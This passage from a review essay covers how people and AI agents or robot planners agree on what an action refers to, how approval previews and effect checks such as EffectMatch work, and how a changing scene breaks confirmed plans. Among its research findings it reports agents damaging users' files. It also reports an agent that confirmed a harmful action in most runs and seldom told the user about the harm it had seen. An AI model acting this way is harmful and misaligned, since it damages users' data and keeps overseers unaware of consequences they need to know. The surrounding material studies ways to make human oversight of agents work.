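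An operation can also have effects that nobody mentioned. In another of their examples, an agent marks an invoice as paid, and the database automatically adds a notification. The operator had agreed to the invoice, the operation and the new status, but not to the notification.

### Inferring the action from the situation

Often the situation makes clear which action somebody means. *An Integrated Architecture for Common Ground in Collaboration* (Geib, George et al., 2022) gives an example from search and rescue, in which a player asks a teammate for a hand with "the victim in Room 23". The room has two victims, but only the critically injured one needs two people, so the player must mean that one. A system that used only the words would ask unnecessarily which victim the player meant.

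Their architecture combines dialogue with plan recognition, which infers what people are trying to do from what they have done so far. The plan recogniser, ELEXIR, starts from a grammar in which designers specify which actions lead to which goals, and in what order. It builds explanations from the actions it observes. Each explanation is a possible plan, including the steps still to come, and has a probability. ELEXIR can also recognise several plans that a person pursues at once. If one goal requires action A and then B, and another requires C and then D, it can recognise both in the sequence A, C, B, D.

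ELEXIR calculates the probability that a player will treat a victim by adding up the weights of the explanations in which the player does so and dividing by the total weight of all explanations. For example, if the weights are 0.5 for treating the victim, 0.3 for clearing rubble and 0.2 for doing both, the probability is 0.7. The dialogue part of the system turns what people say into constraints, and any explanation that conflicts with them is discarded. The team has reached common ground, as Geib and colleagues define it, when the public information leaves only one interpretation and everyone has committed to it.

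In one demonstration, a player picks up a medical kit and a hammer and leaves the room. The player could be going to treat a victim or to clear rubble, so the system asks which. When the player says they are going to help the victim, the system drops the other explanation. If the player announces this first, the system doesn't need to ask.

In another run, the player takes only the hammer, so the system plans to treat the victim itself. Because it is carrying both tools, it calculates that anyone who can't see its plan could explain its departure in two ways, so it tells the player where it is going. The warehouse planner could do the same calculation. It is about to take B17 to bay 3, but an operator who sees the robot drive to the door might think it is only going to push the crate aside.

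The demonstration is a proof of concept with hand-written plans, and Geib and colleagues did not test it with users. They warn that the system's explanations may not match the way people describe their own plans. The grammar also limits what the system can detect, much as a list of candidate objects does. If the designers gave "archive" only one meaning, the system would find only one explanation and would not ask which meaning the user intended.

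### What a preview has to state

When the context doesn't make clear which action the operator wants, or a mistake would be serious, the planner can show a preview of its plan and wait for approval. The operator can check only what the preview contains. The table lists six things the preview should state, using an invented request to archive the account of a former customer called Lind.

| What the preview states | Example | Mistake the operator could catch |
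|---|---|---|
| Operation | Copy the files to long-term storage and block the login; delete nothing | The planner intends to delete the account |
| Target identifier | Account 5531, J. Lind, Leeds | The planner has chosen another J. Lind |
| Parameters | Keep the files for seven years | A default setting would erase them after 30 days |
| Order | Copy the files, check the copy, then block the login | The planner would block the login before it has a good copy |
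| Expected result | Status "archived", with 212 files in storage | The planner has found only some of the files |
| What must stay unchanged | Lind's open invoices, the shared folder, all other accounts | Archiving would close the invoices too |

The last row is the hardest to write because almost everything should stay unchanged. A workable preview can name the things most at risk and treat any change it does not propose as unapproved.

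Approval prompts in existing software can leave out most of this information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 31 of them, the prompt gave the user too little information, typically showing a command without its effects on the files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run. In 80 of the reports, users had turned on automatic approval because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts per session. Because the sample includes only cases of damage, it can't be used to estimate how often a poor prompt leads to damage, but it does suggest that people learn to stop reading prompts that are uninformative.

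People want to preview some of an agent's actions, but not all of them. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), nearly all the students were unhappy that an agent had sent an email without showing it to them first, but some of the same students wanted no interruptions while it searched their files. The paper recommends a preview and an explicit confirmation before any action that is irreversible or visible to other people.

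It also points out that previewing every step may not be feasible when later steps depend on earlier results. For example, if the operator asks the planner to archive whichever of two accounts is idle, the planner can't name the account until it has checked which one is idle. The preview would have to state the rule for choosing, and the planner would then stop again to confirm the account number before changing anything.

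Frequent checks also take time. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that people who discover a mistake at the end typically go back through the whole history, diagnose the problem, correct it and have the agent redo the work. The paper weighs this against the time it takes to review every action. In an invented example, a plan has ten steps, each check takes half a minute, and finding and redoing a mistake at the end takes 15 minutes. Checking every step takes 5 minutes. If the agent gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, something goes wrong in 40 per cent of runs, and a single check at the end takes 6.5 minutes on average, including repairs. With 99 per cent accuracy, the average falls to 1.9 minutes, and the single check is faster. The example ignores the small repairs needed when checking every step, and the comparison doesn't apply to actions that can't be undone, such as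 sending an email.

### How often reviewers catch a faulty plan

A complete preview helps only if people notice its errors. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) gave 248 online participants six everyday tasks in a simulated environment, such as booking a flight or repaying a credit card. An agent based on GPT-3.5-turbo wrote a numbered plan for each task, then turned each main step into one action. One group of participants could edit the plan, another could approve or correct each action as it came up, a third could do both, and a fourth could do neither. All participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome.

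Three of the plans were faulty. The table shows how many people distrusted them in the two groups that couldn't edit plans. In the other two groups, the published figures combine people who distrusted a bad plan with people who had repaired it. The last column shows how often the agent succeeded when it ran the plan without human involvement.

| Task | Fault in the plan | Participants who distrusted it, by group | Success without human involvement |
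|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | One main step contains both exchanges, so the agent carries out only one | 11% and 20% | 0% |
| Credit card repayment | No step looks up the full card number | 21% and 11% | 78% |
| Television repair | The last step matches no available action | 10% and 3% | 44% |

On average, about 13 per cent of these participants distrusted a faulty plan. The average for the three sound plans was also about 13 per cent, so the participants' distrust was practically useless for identifying faulty plans.

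The result is a little less damning than it looks. The credit card plan usually worked despite its fault, so trusting it was reasonable. The currency plan is the clearest case of misplaced trust, since it always failed and at least 80 per cent of participants in each group trusted it. But its text listed both exchanges, each with a line to confirm that it had succeeded, so comparing the plan with the request line by line would have found nothing missing. Participants could see the fault only if they remembered from the tutorial that the agent turns each main step into a single action. He et al. suggest showing the predicted action next to each step, which would have revealed that one exchange had no action.

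Letting people edit the plans helped a little in one task and did harm elsewhere. Of the 121 participants who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. Success in the currency task rose from zero to 10 and 13 per cent in the two editing groups. But people also damaged sound plans. In an alarm-setting task, success was 95 and 89 per cent in the groups that did not edit the plan, and 75 and 82 per cent in the groups that could edit it.

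Approving individual actions worked better in the travel task, where the plan was sound but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. The groups that checked each action had success rates of 23 and 22 per cent, compared with 6 and 3 per cent in the groups that didn't. Even with these checks, more than three quarters of the trips were wrong.

A sound plan often led to a wrong result in other tasks too. He et al. examined 717 cases in which the plan had the top quality rating, and 235 of them failed. In nearly half of the failures, the agent had chosen the right actions but given at least one of them a wrong parameter, such as a time or an account number. An operator who approves a plan written in prose has not seen these values, so the preview needs to show them exactly as the tool will receive them.

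Current models are far more capable than GPT-3.5-turbo and would presumably make fewer of these errors. That wouldn't make the remaining errors easier to spot, and a model that writes better may produce more convincing faulty plans. The participants were also handling imaginary money, for a bonus of £0.05 per good plan or correct result. Operators who pay real invoices have more reason to read carefully, though they may become less careful after approving a few hundred.

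Better displays have had mixed results. In three user studies of an agent that operates a computer, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed small but consequential errors in a long record of the agent's steps. A new display listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy, so the added confidence is of doubtful value for confirming an action.

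Making reviewers answer a question may work better than giving them more to read. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI plans and drafts for writing tasks. Before reviewing the draft, some had to answer questions about what the plan assumed, and others about what would happen if a key step changed. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance on the AI the most, without increasing cognitive load. Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, even though they worked less well, and combining the two kinds seemed to add no benefit. Reviewing a draft is very different from approving a payment, but a planner could ask "which supplier should receive this money?" before it shows the supplier it has chosen.

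Operators can't rely on the planner to volunteer a harmful effect either. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents on tasks in which one page revealed that completing the task would do harm. In three versions, the agent had to pass through that page. DeepSeek received the page before the decision in every run, yet it confirmed the harmful action in 39 to 87 per cent of runs, depending on the version. It told the user about the harm in very few of these runs. When the information was in an email that the task didn't require them to read, agents almost never opened it. An agent's preview can therefore omit effects that the agent has seen, as well as those it never looked for.

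### EffectMatch and invoice 4711

EffectMatch, the system that Zhang and colleagues built, checks what an operation has changed before the change becomes permanent. In their running example, an application approves changing the status of invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid". The approval is a fixed set of permitted changes, called A:

A = {{invoice 4711, status: pending → paid}}

The double braces mark a multiset, a collection in which repeated items count separately, so that two payments don't pass for one. Anything within the monitored part of the database that A does not list must stay unchanged. The agent then runs its command, and the database reports success. But the database also has a trigger, a small program that runs automatically when a row changes, and this trigger inserts a notification. The set of changes that actually occurred, E, is therefore

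E = {{invoice 4711, status: pending → paid; insert a notification for 4711}}.

Reading the invoice back would not have exposed the problem, because the invoice is marked "paid". EffectMatch compares E with A and produces one of three outcomes.

| Outcome | Condition | Example | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXACT | The record of changes is complete and E equals A | Only the status changed | EffectMatch saves the change and lets later tasks start |
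| DIVERGED | The record is complete and E differs from A | The trigger also inserted a notification | EffectMatch undoes both changes if it still can, and blocks later tasks |
| INDETERMINATE | EffectMatch can't establish that the record is complete | A payment request went out, but the reply got lost | EffectMatch blocks later tasks and does not resend the payment |

Before running a command on a database, EffectMatch checks every route by which the command could cause a lasting change. It must be able to observe or block each one, and it does not start if it can't classify a route. It then runs the command in a transaction, a group of changes that the database can keep or discard as a unit, and holds the transaction open.

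Additional triggers record every write to the monitored tables, including writes by other triggers. EffectMatch makes the database run any delayed triggers immediately, so that their effects can't appear after the comparison. For invoice 4711, it finds the extra notification and discards the whole transaction, so the invoice stays "pending". Finally, EffectMatch stores the decision, so that another program doesn't read the command's "success" and start the next task.

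The approval is valid for one use, and only while the state of the task is unchanged. If somebody blocklists the invoice's supplier after the approval, EffectMatch does not proceed, even though the command is the same. It also marks the approval as used before the first write, so a second attempt needs a new approval even if the first attempt crashed halfway.

Showing the reviewer more before execution has a limit, which Zhang and colleagues illustrate with 38 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the information available before execution was identical, but only one task had a hidden effect. A reviewer who approves one task in a pair must therefore approve the other, so a reviewer who approves x clean tasks can stop at most 38 − x hidden effects. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as the reviewer, approved 8 clean tasks and stopped 30 hidden effects, but it also held up the other 30 clean tasks. A human reviewer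 with the same information would face the same limit. Checking the results after execution allowed all 38 clean tasks and caught all 38 hidden effects.

### Tests of EffectMatch

The largest test used 206 public tasks from shopping, customer support and travel. Zhang and colleagues ran each task three times without faults, three times with a write left out and three times with a write duplicated. They compared EffectMatch with running the tools directly and with a simpler safeguard that discards the work whenever a tool reports an error.

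| Results saved, out of 618 runs | Direct | Discard on error | EffectMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct results without a fault | 618 | 597 | 618 |
| Incorrect results with a write left out | 354 | 138 | 0 |
| Incorrect results with a duplicated write | 138 | 138 | 0 |

The simpler safeguard missed every harmful duplication because the tools had reported no error. It also rejected 21 correct results in which the agent's log recorded an error and a successful recovery. EffectMatch's perfect score is less surprising, since the approved result for each task came from an earlier, correct run of the same task. The test therefore shows that EffectMatch can compare a result with a correct answer it is given.

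Zhang and colleagues ran a smaller but more demanding test on 12 business tasks. They worked out the approved result beforehand from the request, the initial data and the business rules, then introduced four kinds of fault: a missing write, a duplicated write, an altered value and an unrelated change. The result was wrong in 39 combinations of task and fault. EffectMatch rejected all 39 in each of three repetitions (117 runs) and saved the correct result in all 36 runs without a fault. In nine of the 12 tasks, duplicating a write didn't change the result. EffectMatch allowed those runs because in these tests it checks the final state, not the steps taken to reach it.

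The researchers planted all these faults. When they let DeepSeek and GPT-5.6 Sol agents do six tasks on their own, all 108 runs produced the right result, so there were no mistakes for EffectMatch to catch. In three of the 54 runs with EffectMatch, a flaw in how the runs finished initially prevented the correct result from being saved, and the researchers then fixed it. The experiments therefore give good evidence that the comparison works, but very little evidence of how often it would catch an agent's own mistakes.

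The added delay is unlikely to be an obstacle. Checking added about one millisecond to a typical business task, and certifying the possible routes to a lasting change added about 15 milliseconds to a database operation.

### Who writes the specification

Writing A takes the most work. For the order with the phone case, somebody has to specify which items qualify for cancellation, how much to refund and by what method. The rule then works for other orders too, so the effort makes more sense for a company that handles thousands of cancellations than for an operator who wants to archive one account. The agent can't derive A from its own command, because EffectMatch would then check only that the agent did what it had decided to do. A second model could draft A from the operator's words, but it too would have to interpret "archive", and the operator would have to check its draft.

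EffectMatch also needs a system whose changes it can observe. Many remote services can't keep a change provisional, so EffectMatch can detect a mismatch only after the change takes effect. In a test on GitHub, it read back five fields of a discussion entry after changing it. It detected that something else had altered the title and blocked the next task, but it couldn't identify the source of the alteration and left the altered title in place.

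Confirming effects is even harder for a robot, because it can't lift a crate provisionally, check every consequence, and undo the lift if it has crushed something. A camera may show that B17 has reached bay 3 but not show the dent in the crate next to it.

EffectMatch can't detect a mistake in the approval, even with a complete specification and a fully observable database. If the operator wants to pay invoice 4171 but misreads the preview and approves 4711, EffectMatch will compare the change made to invoice 4711 with the approval and return EXACT.

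## When the scene changes during the conversation

A preview or a highlighted crate shows the scene at one moment, and the scene can change before the operator answers. In the warehouse, the planner asked about B17 at 9:00 and the operator answered at 9:01. Suppose the worker swaps the crates during that minute instead of at 9:04. The operator, still looking at a picture from 9:00, replies "yes, the one on the left". That is B17 in the picture, but the swap has put B42 on the left of the door.

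To interpret this reply, the planner has to identify which scene the operator was looking at. If it was the 9:00 picture, the planner can look up which crate was on the left at 9:00, find that it was B17, and then look up where B17 is now. This requires a record of past positions, so it fails if the world model overwrites B17's old position with the new one.

The operator and the planner can also lose their shared referent when an object leaves one party's view, so that they no longer see the same candidates, or when the operator corrects the request while the planner is preparing to carry it out. Both problems arise while the two are still talking, so they have a chance to repair them. They lose that chance once the operator has confirmed and turned to other work.

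### A photo from before the robot moved

*Human-Robot Dialogue Annotation for Multi-Modal Common Ground* (Bonial, Lukin and colleagues, 2024) describes a case from SCOUT, a collection of conversations in which a human commander directed a distant robot around an abandoned house. The commander had to count doorways, shovels and shoes, and look for signs that somebody had been there recently. There was no live video, as in a disaster area with a poor connection, but the commander had a coarse map from the robot's laser scanner and could ask for a photo at any time.

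In one exchange, the commander looks at the latest photo and tells the robot to continue down the hallway in front of it, underneath the overhead light. But the robot has moved since taking the photo. It replies that it doesn't see an overhead light from its current position and offers to send a new photo. The commander accepts, looks at the new photo, and tells the robot to keep going forward, to the right of the red bucket.

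Only the robot's position had changed, but the effect was the same as if the house had changed, because the commander's words fitted the scene in the photo and not the one in front of the robot. The robot helped by naming the phrase that had failed. If it had only reported that it couldn't carry out the instruction, the commander would have had to guess whether the problem was the hallway, the light or the robot's wheels. The commander then found a better landmark in the new photo, so nobody had to work out where the light had gone.

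A hidden researcher was playing the robot, so the exchange is an example of good repair but not evidence that an AI system would manage it. It was also an easy case, because the outdated description matched nothing. If a second light had hung further along the hallway, the robot would have found a match and driven under the wrong light. A planner can guard against this by storing, with each instruction, which picture the operator had on the screen and how far the robot has moved since. If the robot has moved far, the planner can send a new picture even though the operator's words still seem to fit. Commanders sometimes asked for new pictures themselves. In another exchange, the commander tells the robot to turn 45 degrees to the left and take a photo, so that the next instruction is based on a current view.

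### Agreeing on a moving dot

Udagawa and Aizawa (2021), in *Maintaining Common Ground in Dynamic Environments*, measured how often people lose a shared referent when the scene changes. They used a game in which two players chat about grey dots of different sizes and shades. Each player sees a round section of the same surface, with seven dots to choose from. The sections overlap, so both players can see four, five or six of the same dots, but neither knows which ones.

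At the start of each turn, the dots drift along curved paths. When they stop, the players talk and each selects a dot. If both have selected the same one, their views shift to different sections of the surface and the next turn begins. The game ends at the first mismatch or after five turns. The players can't follow a single dot through all five turns, because no dot stays in both views for more than three selections in a row. They can replay the movements whenever they like, so the game doesn't depend on memory.

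Udagawa and Aizawa collected 5,617 usable conversations from 462 online workers. They removed games in which players had guessed too early or otherwise ignored the instructions, but kept games that players had failed while following them. Pairs succeeded in an average of 3.31 of the five turns, and 53.5 per cent completed all five. The table compares their results with those from an earlier version of the game in which the dots did not move.

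| Turn | Success with 4, 5 and 6 shared dots | Messages per turn | Words per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only turn, dots standing still | 66%, 77%, 87% | 4.8 | 12.4 |
| First turn, moving dots | 73%, 82%, 88% | 3.2 | 11.0 |
| Later turn, previous dot still visible to both | 95%, 97%, 98% | 2.3 | 5.9 |
| Later turn, previous dot gone from at least one view | 82%, 88%, 92% | 3.5 | 11.7 |

The last two rows separate retaining common ground from updating it, two tasks that are often both called "maintaining" it. Players retain common ground when the dot they agreed on is still visible to both and they select it again. The binding stays the same, and they only need to check that neither has lost it. They update common ground when the dot has gone from at least one player's view. They then have to notice the loss, drop the old binding and agree on a new one.

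Retaining took about 14 words per turn (the product of the last two columns). Updating took about 41, slightly more than the roughly 35 that players needed on the first turn, before they had agreed on anything. Updating was also more common, because the old dot had gone in 63 per cent of the later turns.

Despite the extra talk, players who had lost their dot did better than players on their first turn. Udagawa and Aizawa conclude that people use the earlier agreement to reach the next one more reliably. This is plausible because a player can describe a new dot by its relation to the old one, but the rules of the game probably explain part of the difference. The first mismatch ended the game, so only pairs that had already succeeded reached the later turns, and these pairs would have been better than average. Skill did vary, with the ten best workers averaging 4.24 successful turns.

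Somewhat surprisingly, the first two rows show that players agreed on a first dot more often when the dots moved, especially when they had only four dots in common. Movement gives people more to describe, and two dots that look alike may take very different paths. But the two sets of games came from separate collections, so other differences may have contributed. A moving object can similarly be easier for an operator and a planner to single out than a stationary one, if both saw it move.

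### The language of a changing scene

To see how players talked about the movement, Udagawa and Aizawa hand-labelled the messages in 100 of the more successful conversations. About 33 per cent of messages described a change, such as a small dark dot travelling southwest. About 24 per cent described where things were at the end of the turn, and between 5 and 6 per cent referred to an earlier state. One message can belong to several of these groups or to none.

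When the old dot was still there, players often just asked "same again?" When it had gone, some said so. One player reported having lost the light dot but still seeing the darker one that had been on its left. The player was identifying a visible dot by its former position beside one that was no longer visible. A system that looked for a dark dot beside a light one in the current view would find either nothing or the wrong pair. Other players didn't mention the loss and began describing a new dot, leaving their partner to infer that the old one was gone.

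The players also described movement loosely. They called a curved path "straight down", and said two dots moved "toward each other" when they travelled at right angles for most of the way. These descriptions were precise enough to single out the dot among the others in view. A planner that took them literally would reject the dot the operator meant.

These habits suggest that the warehouse planner should preserve the tense of the operator's words, because "the crate that was by the door" and "the crate by the door" can refer to different crates at 9:05. It should also tell the operator when it loses sight of an object. If it says "I can no longer see B17", the operator can stop using B17 as a landmark. An operator in an office has few other ways of finding out.

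### What the 2021 model could do

Udagawa and Aizawa also trained a small neural network to play the game. In the first test, it received one player's view and the real conversation, and had to predict which of the seven dots that player had selected. Three people did the same task for 50 conversations.

| Turn | Model, told the previous selection | Model, not told | People, not told |
|---|---|---|---|
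| First turn | 76.4% | 76.1% | 97.0% |
| Later turn, previous dot still visible to both | 96.6% | 83.3% | 98.2% |
| Later turn, previous dot gone from at least one view | 67.4% | 67.8% | 95.8% |

The model was 15 points behind people at retaining a referent when it wasn't told which dot the player had selected last time. In the first column, it scored almost as well as people, but it had been given that information and could score well by choosing the same dot again. The information made no difference to updating, where the model was wrong in about a third of cases.

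The model also made little use of the movement, although people talked about it most. Its scores changed by less than 1.5 points when it received only the final position of the dots instead of the whole animation.

In the second test, the model had to play the whole game, producing messages as well as interpreting them. The ranges in the next table run from four to six shared dots.

| Result | Model with a copy of itself | Model with a person | Two people |
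|---|---|---|---|
| Success on the first turn | 47–80% | 44.5% | 80.5% |
| Success when the previous dot was still visible to both | over 99% | 81.9% | 96.7% |
| Success when the previous dot had gone from at least one view | 49–82% | 44.4% | 86.6% |
| Average number of successful turns | 1.94 | 1.00 | 3.31 |

After losing a dot, the model did no better than on its first turn. It apparently started over each time and gained nothing from the earlier agreement.

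The 2021 model almost never failed to retain a dot when it played with a copy of itself, but it failed nearly one time in five with a person. Two copies can share a habit, such as always repeating the last selection, that a human partner doesn't follow. When the model received no animation, it played slightly better with its copy (2.02 turns) but worse with people (0.79), presumably because people talk about how the dots move. Success between copies is therefore a poor measure of common ground, including for newer models. In *Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground*, Imai, İnan and colleagues (2025) had three commercial vision-language models play reference games with copies of themselves and found that a high score did not indicate successful grounding.

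The network was tiny by today's standards and learned only from conversations about dots, so its failures don't show how a current model would perform. The difference between retaining and updating a referent still matters when testing current models, because a system that only repeats its last answer can score well on a test where the referent usually stays the same.

Two later systems play the version of the dot game in which the dots stand still. *Reference-Centric Models for Grounded Collaborative Dialogue* (2021) uses this version because neither player knows what the other can see. The system in *Symbolic Planning and Code Generation for Grounded Dialogue* (2023) estimates whether the partner can see each dot and plans its messages to improve those estimates. A robot that kept such estimates for the commander's photo would have a record that the overhead light was in the commander's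 view but not in its own. In a changing scene, it would have to update the estimates after every movement.

Research on robots that follow directions has a similar gap. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) reports that most datasets and benchmarks in that field assume a "frozen world" that does not change during a task. In real buildings, moving people and objects often hide the target or push the robot off its path.

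### Old beliefs and new observations

Some recent evidence comes from tests in which a model explores a changing scene without a conversation partner. These tests measure belief inertia, a system's tendency to keep a belief after an observation contradicts it. A planner with this fault could receive a new picture from the door, showing B42 on the left, and keep telling the operator that B17 is there.

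Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Space*, let GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro explore three connected rooms containing 12 objects. They then moved or turned four objects and asked each model, which still had the record of its first visit, to explore again and identify the changes. In one version of the task the models received images, and in the other they received short descriptions, such as that a chair was near and to the front left.

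To measure how strongly the old position of an object still attracted the model's estimate, they used the formula

pull = cos θ × exp(−d² / 2σ²).

Here θ is the angle, measured at the object's true new position, between the directions to the old and new estimates. The distance between the two estimates is d, and σ is the model's typical error on objects that had not moved. The pull is high if the new estimate is wrong in the direction of the old one and very close to it.

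Suppose a crate has moved four metres to the right, and σ is one metre. If the model places the crate only one metre to the right of its old position, the old position and the model's estimate lie in the same direction from the true position, so cos θ is 1. With d = 1, the pull is about 0.61. If the model places the crate five metres to the right, its error is on the far side of the true position, and the pull is practically zero. The table gives the pull multiplied by 100.

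| Measure | GPT-5.2, text | Gemini 3 Pro, text | GPT-5.2, images | Gemini 3 Pro, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying moved objects (F1, %) | 98.4 | 98.8 | 68.0 | 82.5 |
| Identifying turned objects (F1, %) | 97.9 | 98.7 | 14.3 | 23.9 |
| Pull towards the old position | 12.5 | 5.7 | 34.7 | 14.4 |
| Turned objects still given their old direction (%) | 5.5 | 7.9 | 68.9 | 51.1 |
| Steps taken after the last changed object was in view | 0.6 | 0.2 | 6.2 | 3.2 |

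Both models found nearly every change with text but missed many with images, where GPT-5.2 also kept exploring for about six steps after it had seen everything that had changed. These results favour a planner that receives exact information, such as a label from a scanner, over one that has to judge from a camera picture whether a crate has moved.

The figures for turned objects may reflect poor image recognition as much as inertia. When first shown an object, GPT-5.2 scored only 33.5 per cent for identifying its direction and Gemini 3 Pro 43.8 per cent, with four directions to choose from. A model that can't tell which way a chair faces may give the same guess twice, which the measure counts as keeping an old belief. The bias towards old positions is better evidence of inertia because it takes account of the model's ordinary errors. Newer models have since replaced both of these and may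 recognise images better. However, Zhang, Huang and colleagues had asked the models to look for changes, which a planner in the middle of a conversation is not told to do.

Belief inertia can also occur without visual input. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) studied agents in a text-only simulated household. In their example, an agent is told there is a knife on the table, then reasons that it still needs to find a knife. They found this error both in agents that relied on prompts alone and in agents with special training, and describe it as a predominant fault in failed runs.

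They collected 100 such cases and tested what the agent believed at each point by adding a yes/no question, such as whether the key is in the box, to its record. The score is the model's raw preference for "yes" over "no", minus the same preference when the question is asked without the record, which removes any general leaning towards one answer. If the correct answer is "no", they reverse the sign, so a positive score always means a correct belief. The method seems sound because, in a separate check, the answers matched what the agent wrote in its next step in 96 per cent of the "no" cases and 92 per cent of the "yes" cases.

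Before the action, the scores were close to zero, so the agent had no firm belief. After it chose the action but before it received the result, the scores became strongly negative. They rose slightly when the result arrived but stayed negative. The false belief therefore came from what the agent expected its action to do, and the observation was too weak to correct it. When Wang and colleagues added a correct description of the household to the record, the agents succeeded much more often.

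When Wang and colleagues cut the long record to its last two turns, the agent still ignored the observation in 95 per cent of the cases. A shorter conversation history is therefore unlikely to fix the problem. The researchers had chosen these cases because they showed this problem, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents ignore observations in general.

Their remedy has the agent write out, before each action, what it expected to happen, how this compares with what it observed, and a revised description of the situation. A warehouse planner might write that it expected B17 on the left, that the label there reads B42, and that B17 must have moved. Success rates rose by an average of about 10 percentage points in small models trained to work this way, but by only about 3 points in DeepSeek V3.2, a much larger model that was given the instructions without the training. On unfamiliar household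 tasks, DeepSeek's success rate rose from 47.6 per cent with the usual method, which already included some reasoning before each action, to 49.8 per cent, a gain of about three tasks out of 134.

More reasoning alone doesn't seem to explain the gain. A version of DeepSeek told to reflect several times used more text and completed 46.3 per cent of these tasks. Wang and colleagues argue that their method works because a prediction made beforehand makes a surprise easier to notice. Yet in their design, the model writes its prediction after it has received the observation. The benefit may come from having to compare the prediction with the observation.

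Like the players in the dot game, a planner has to report changes in the scene as well as revise its own beliefs. When the planner learns that B17 is now on the right, the operator doesn't know this yet and still takes "the one on the left" to mean B17. The planner has to report the change before the two can safely use "left" and "right" again.

### When the operator changes the request

An operator may also change the request while the scene stays the same. For example, they might say "take the blue crate to bay 3, no, bay 2", and the planner may have begun work before the correction arrives.

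Many voice systems begin work before the speaker finishes, to avoid an awkward pause. *Voice Agents*, a survey by Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), cites one that predicts the end of a person's turn up to 2.56 seconds ahead. It answers about half a second sooner on average but uses 28 per cent more computing, some of which is discarded. Discarded computing does no harm, but a provisional interpretation can once it crosses what Xu and colleagues call the commitment boundary, where it enters permanent storage, shapes a plan or becomes a request that the system can execute. They recommend separating the system's estimate of when the speaker has stopped from its decision to commit. A planner can then begin computing a route to bay 3 in mid-sentence, and still wait after the sentence ends if it is still unclear who spoke or what they meant.

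Suppose the planner takes "bay 3" as the end of the operator's sentence, computes a route and reserves bay 3 in the warehouse's booking system. A second later it hears "no, bay 2", stops talking, then replies "OK, bay 2". This reply shows only that the planner heard the new words, though the operator could reasonably think the correction has worked. The operator still can't tell whether the robot has a new route or whether bay 3 is still reserved.

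Xu and colleagues looked for evidence on this question and found little. Studies have usually examined how systems ask for clarification separately from how they recover from errors. There is much less direct evidence on the full sequence, in which a spoken correction leads to a new plan and the system cancels the operation it no longer needs. Interruption tests mostly show whether a system stopped talking or resumed properly.

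The cited results give some cause for concern. In one test of 27 model configurations and six kinds of interruption, the system that completed the most tasks was not the one that recovered best. Another test used recordings of people hesitating and correcting themselves while making requests that required a software tool. One real-time model did well at choosing the right tool (an F1 score of 0.876) but completed only 60 per cent of the tasks at the first attempt, and some models committed to the original request before the correction arrived. The tools were simulated, so the test couldn't show whether a system would have cancelled a real booking.

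According to the survey, some early dialogue systems stored each partial interpretation as a unit linked to everything that depended on it. If the speaker withdrew a word, the system could follow the links and revise the rest. In the warehouse, the route and the booking would both be linked to "bay 3", so the system would mark both as out of date after the correction. Newer systems that combine listening, reasoning and planning in one model often lack such clearly separated units, which makes it harder to find out what depends on the withdrawn words.

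Corrections can also depend on the scene as it was before it changed. Suppose the planner asks "B17, on the left?" and the operator answers "no, the other one", meaning B42. If the worker puts a third blue crate by the door before the answer arrives, "the other one" has two possible referents in the current scene. The planner can still resolve it if it has kept the candidate set from when it asked the question.

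Once a robot is moving, the planner can limit how much it has to undo. Xu and colleagues describe MIRA, a humanoid robot controller that predicts the robot's movements further ahead than it releases them to the motors. At any time, the robot is committed to only a short stretch of movement, which it can still cancel. Software actions can't always be divided this way. If a planner has emailed the team at bay 3 to expect a crate, it can only send a second email to correct the first, and the team may already have cleared the space.

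## When the world changes between confirmation and execution

After the operator says "yes" at 9:01 and goes back to other work, only the planner could notice that the worker has swapped the crates. The plan stays the same, but executing it would now move B42.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, give a formal definition of this failure for agents that operate web pages. They write s_c for the state of the page at check time, s_u for its state at use time, and Bind(a, s) for the concrete element or value that action a refers to in state s. The action goes wrong when

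s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u).

If a is "lift the crate on the left of the door", it refers to B17 in the 9:01 state and to B42 in the 9:06 state, so both parts of the condition hold. If the worker had only swept the floor, the state would have changed but the binding would not have, and the robot would still have lifted B17.

Programmers have long called this fault a time-of-check to time-of-use error. In the classic case, a program checks that a user may write to a file with a certain name, then opens the file by that name. Between the two steps, someone makes the name point to a different file. The usual remedy is to open the file first and do everything else, including the check, through the resulting handle, which still refers to the same file if the name changes. Web pages are harder to keep fixed because a browser keeps running a page's scripts and timers while an agent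 decides what to do, and it has no standard way for an outside program to pause them.

### Why reasoning time matters

A script can read a page and click on it within milliseconds, but an agent has to send the page or a screenshot to a language model and wait for the answer. This typically takes 5 to 15 seconds per step, according to Jiang and colleagues. In *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, Xu (2026) timed an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 on ten desktop tasks. The gap between screenshot and action averaged 6.5 seconds and reached 13.2. Longer reasoning may improve the agent's decision, but it also gives the screen more time to change before the agent acts.

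People also take time to decide, but they keep watching the screen and can stop when a window pops up. *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (2025) had already traced the problem to the lack of continuous perception, because the agent plans from a static snapshot and can't see the changes that invalidate the plan.

Part of the problem may lie in training, because developers mostly train agents on tasks such as coding, where nothing changes until the agent acts. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested such an agent on the video game Snake. The game advanced each time the model had written a fixed number of tokens (pieces of words), whether or not it had chosen a move. With 200 tokens between updates, a small model trained on a game that waited for it scored 0.16. It scored 0.56 after training on a game that did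 not wait, and 0.94 when it also received each new state of the game while still reasoning.

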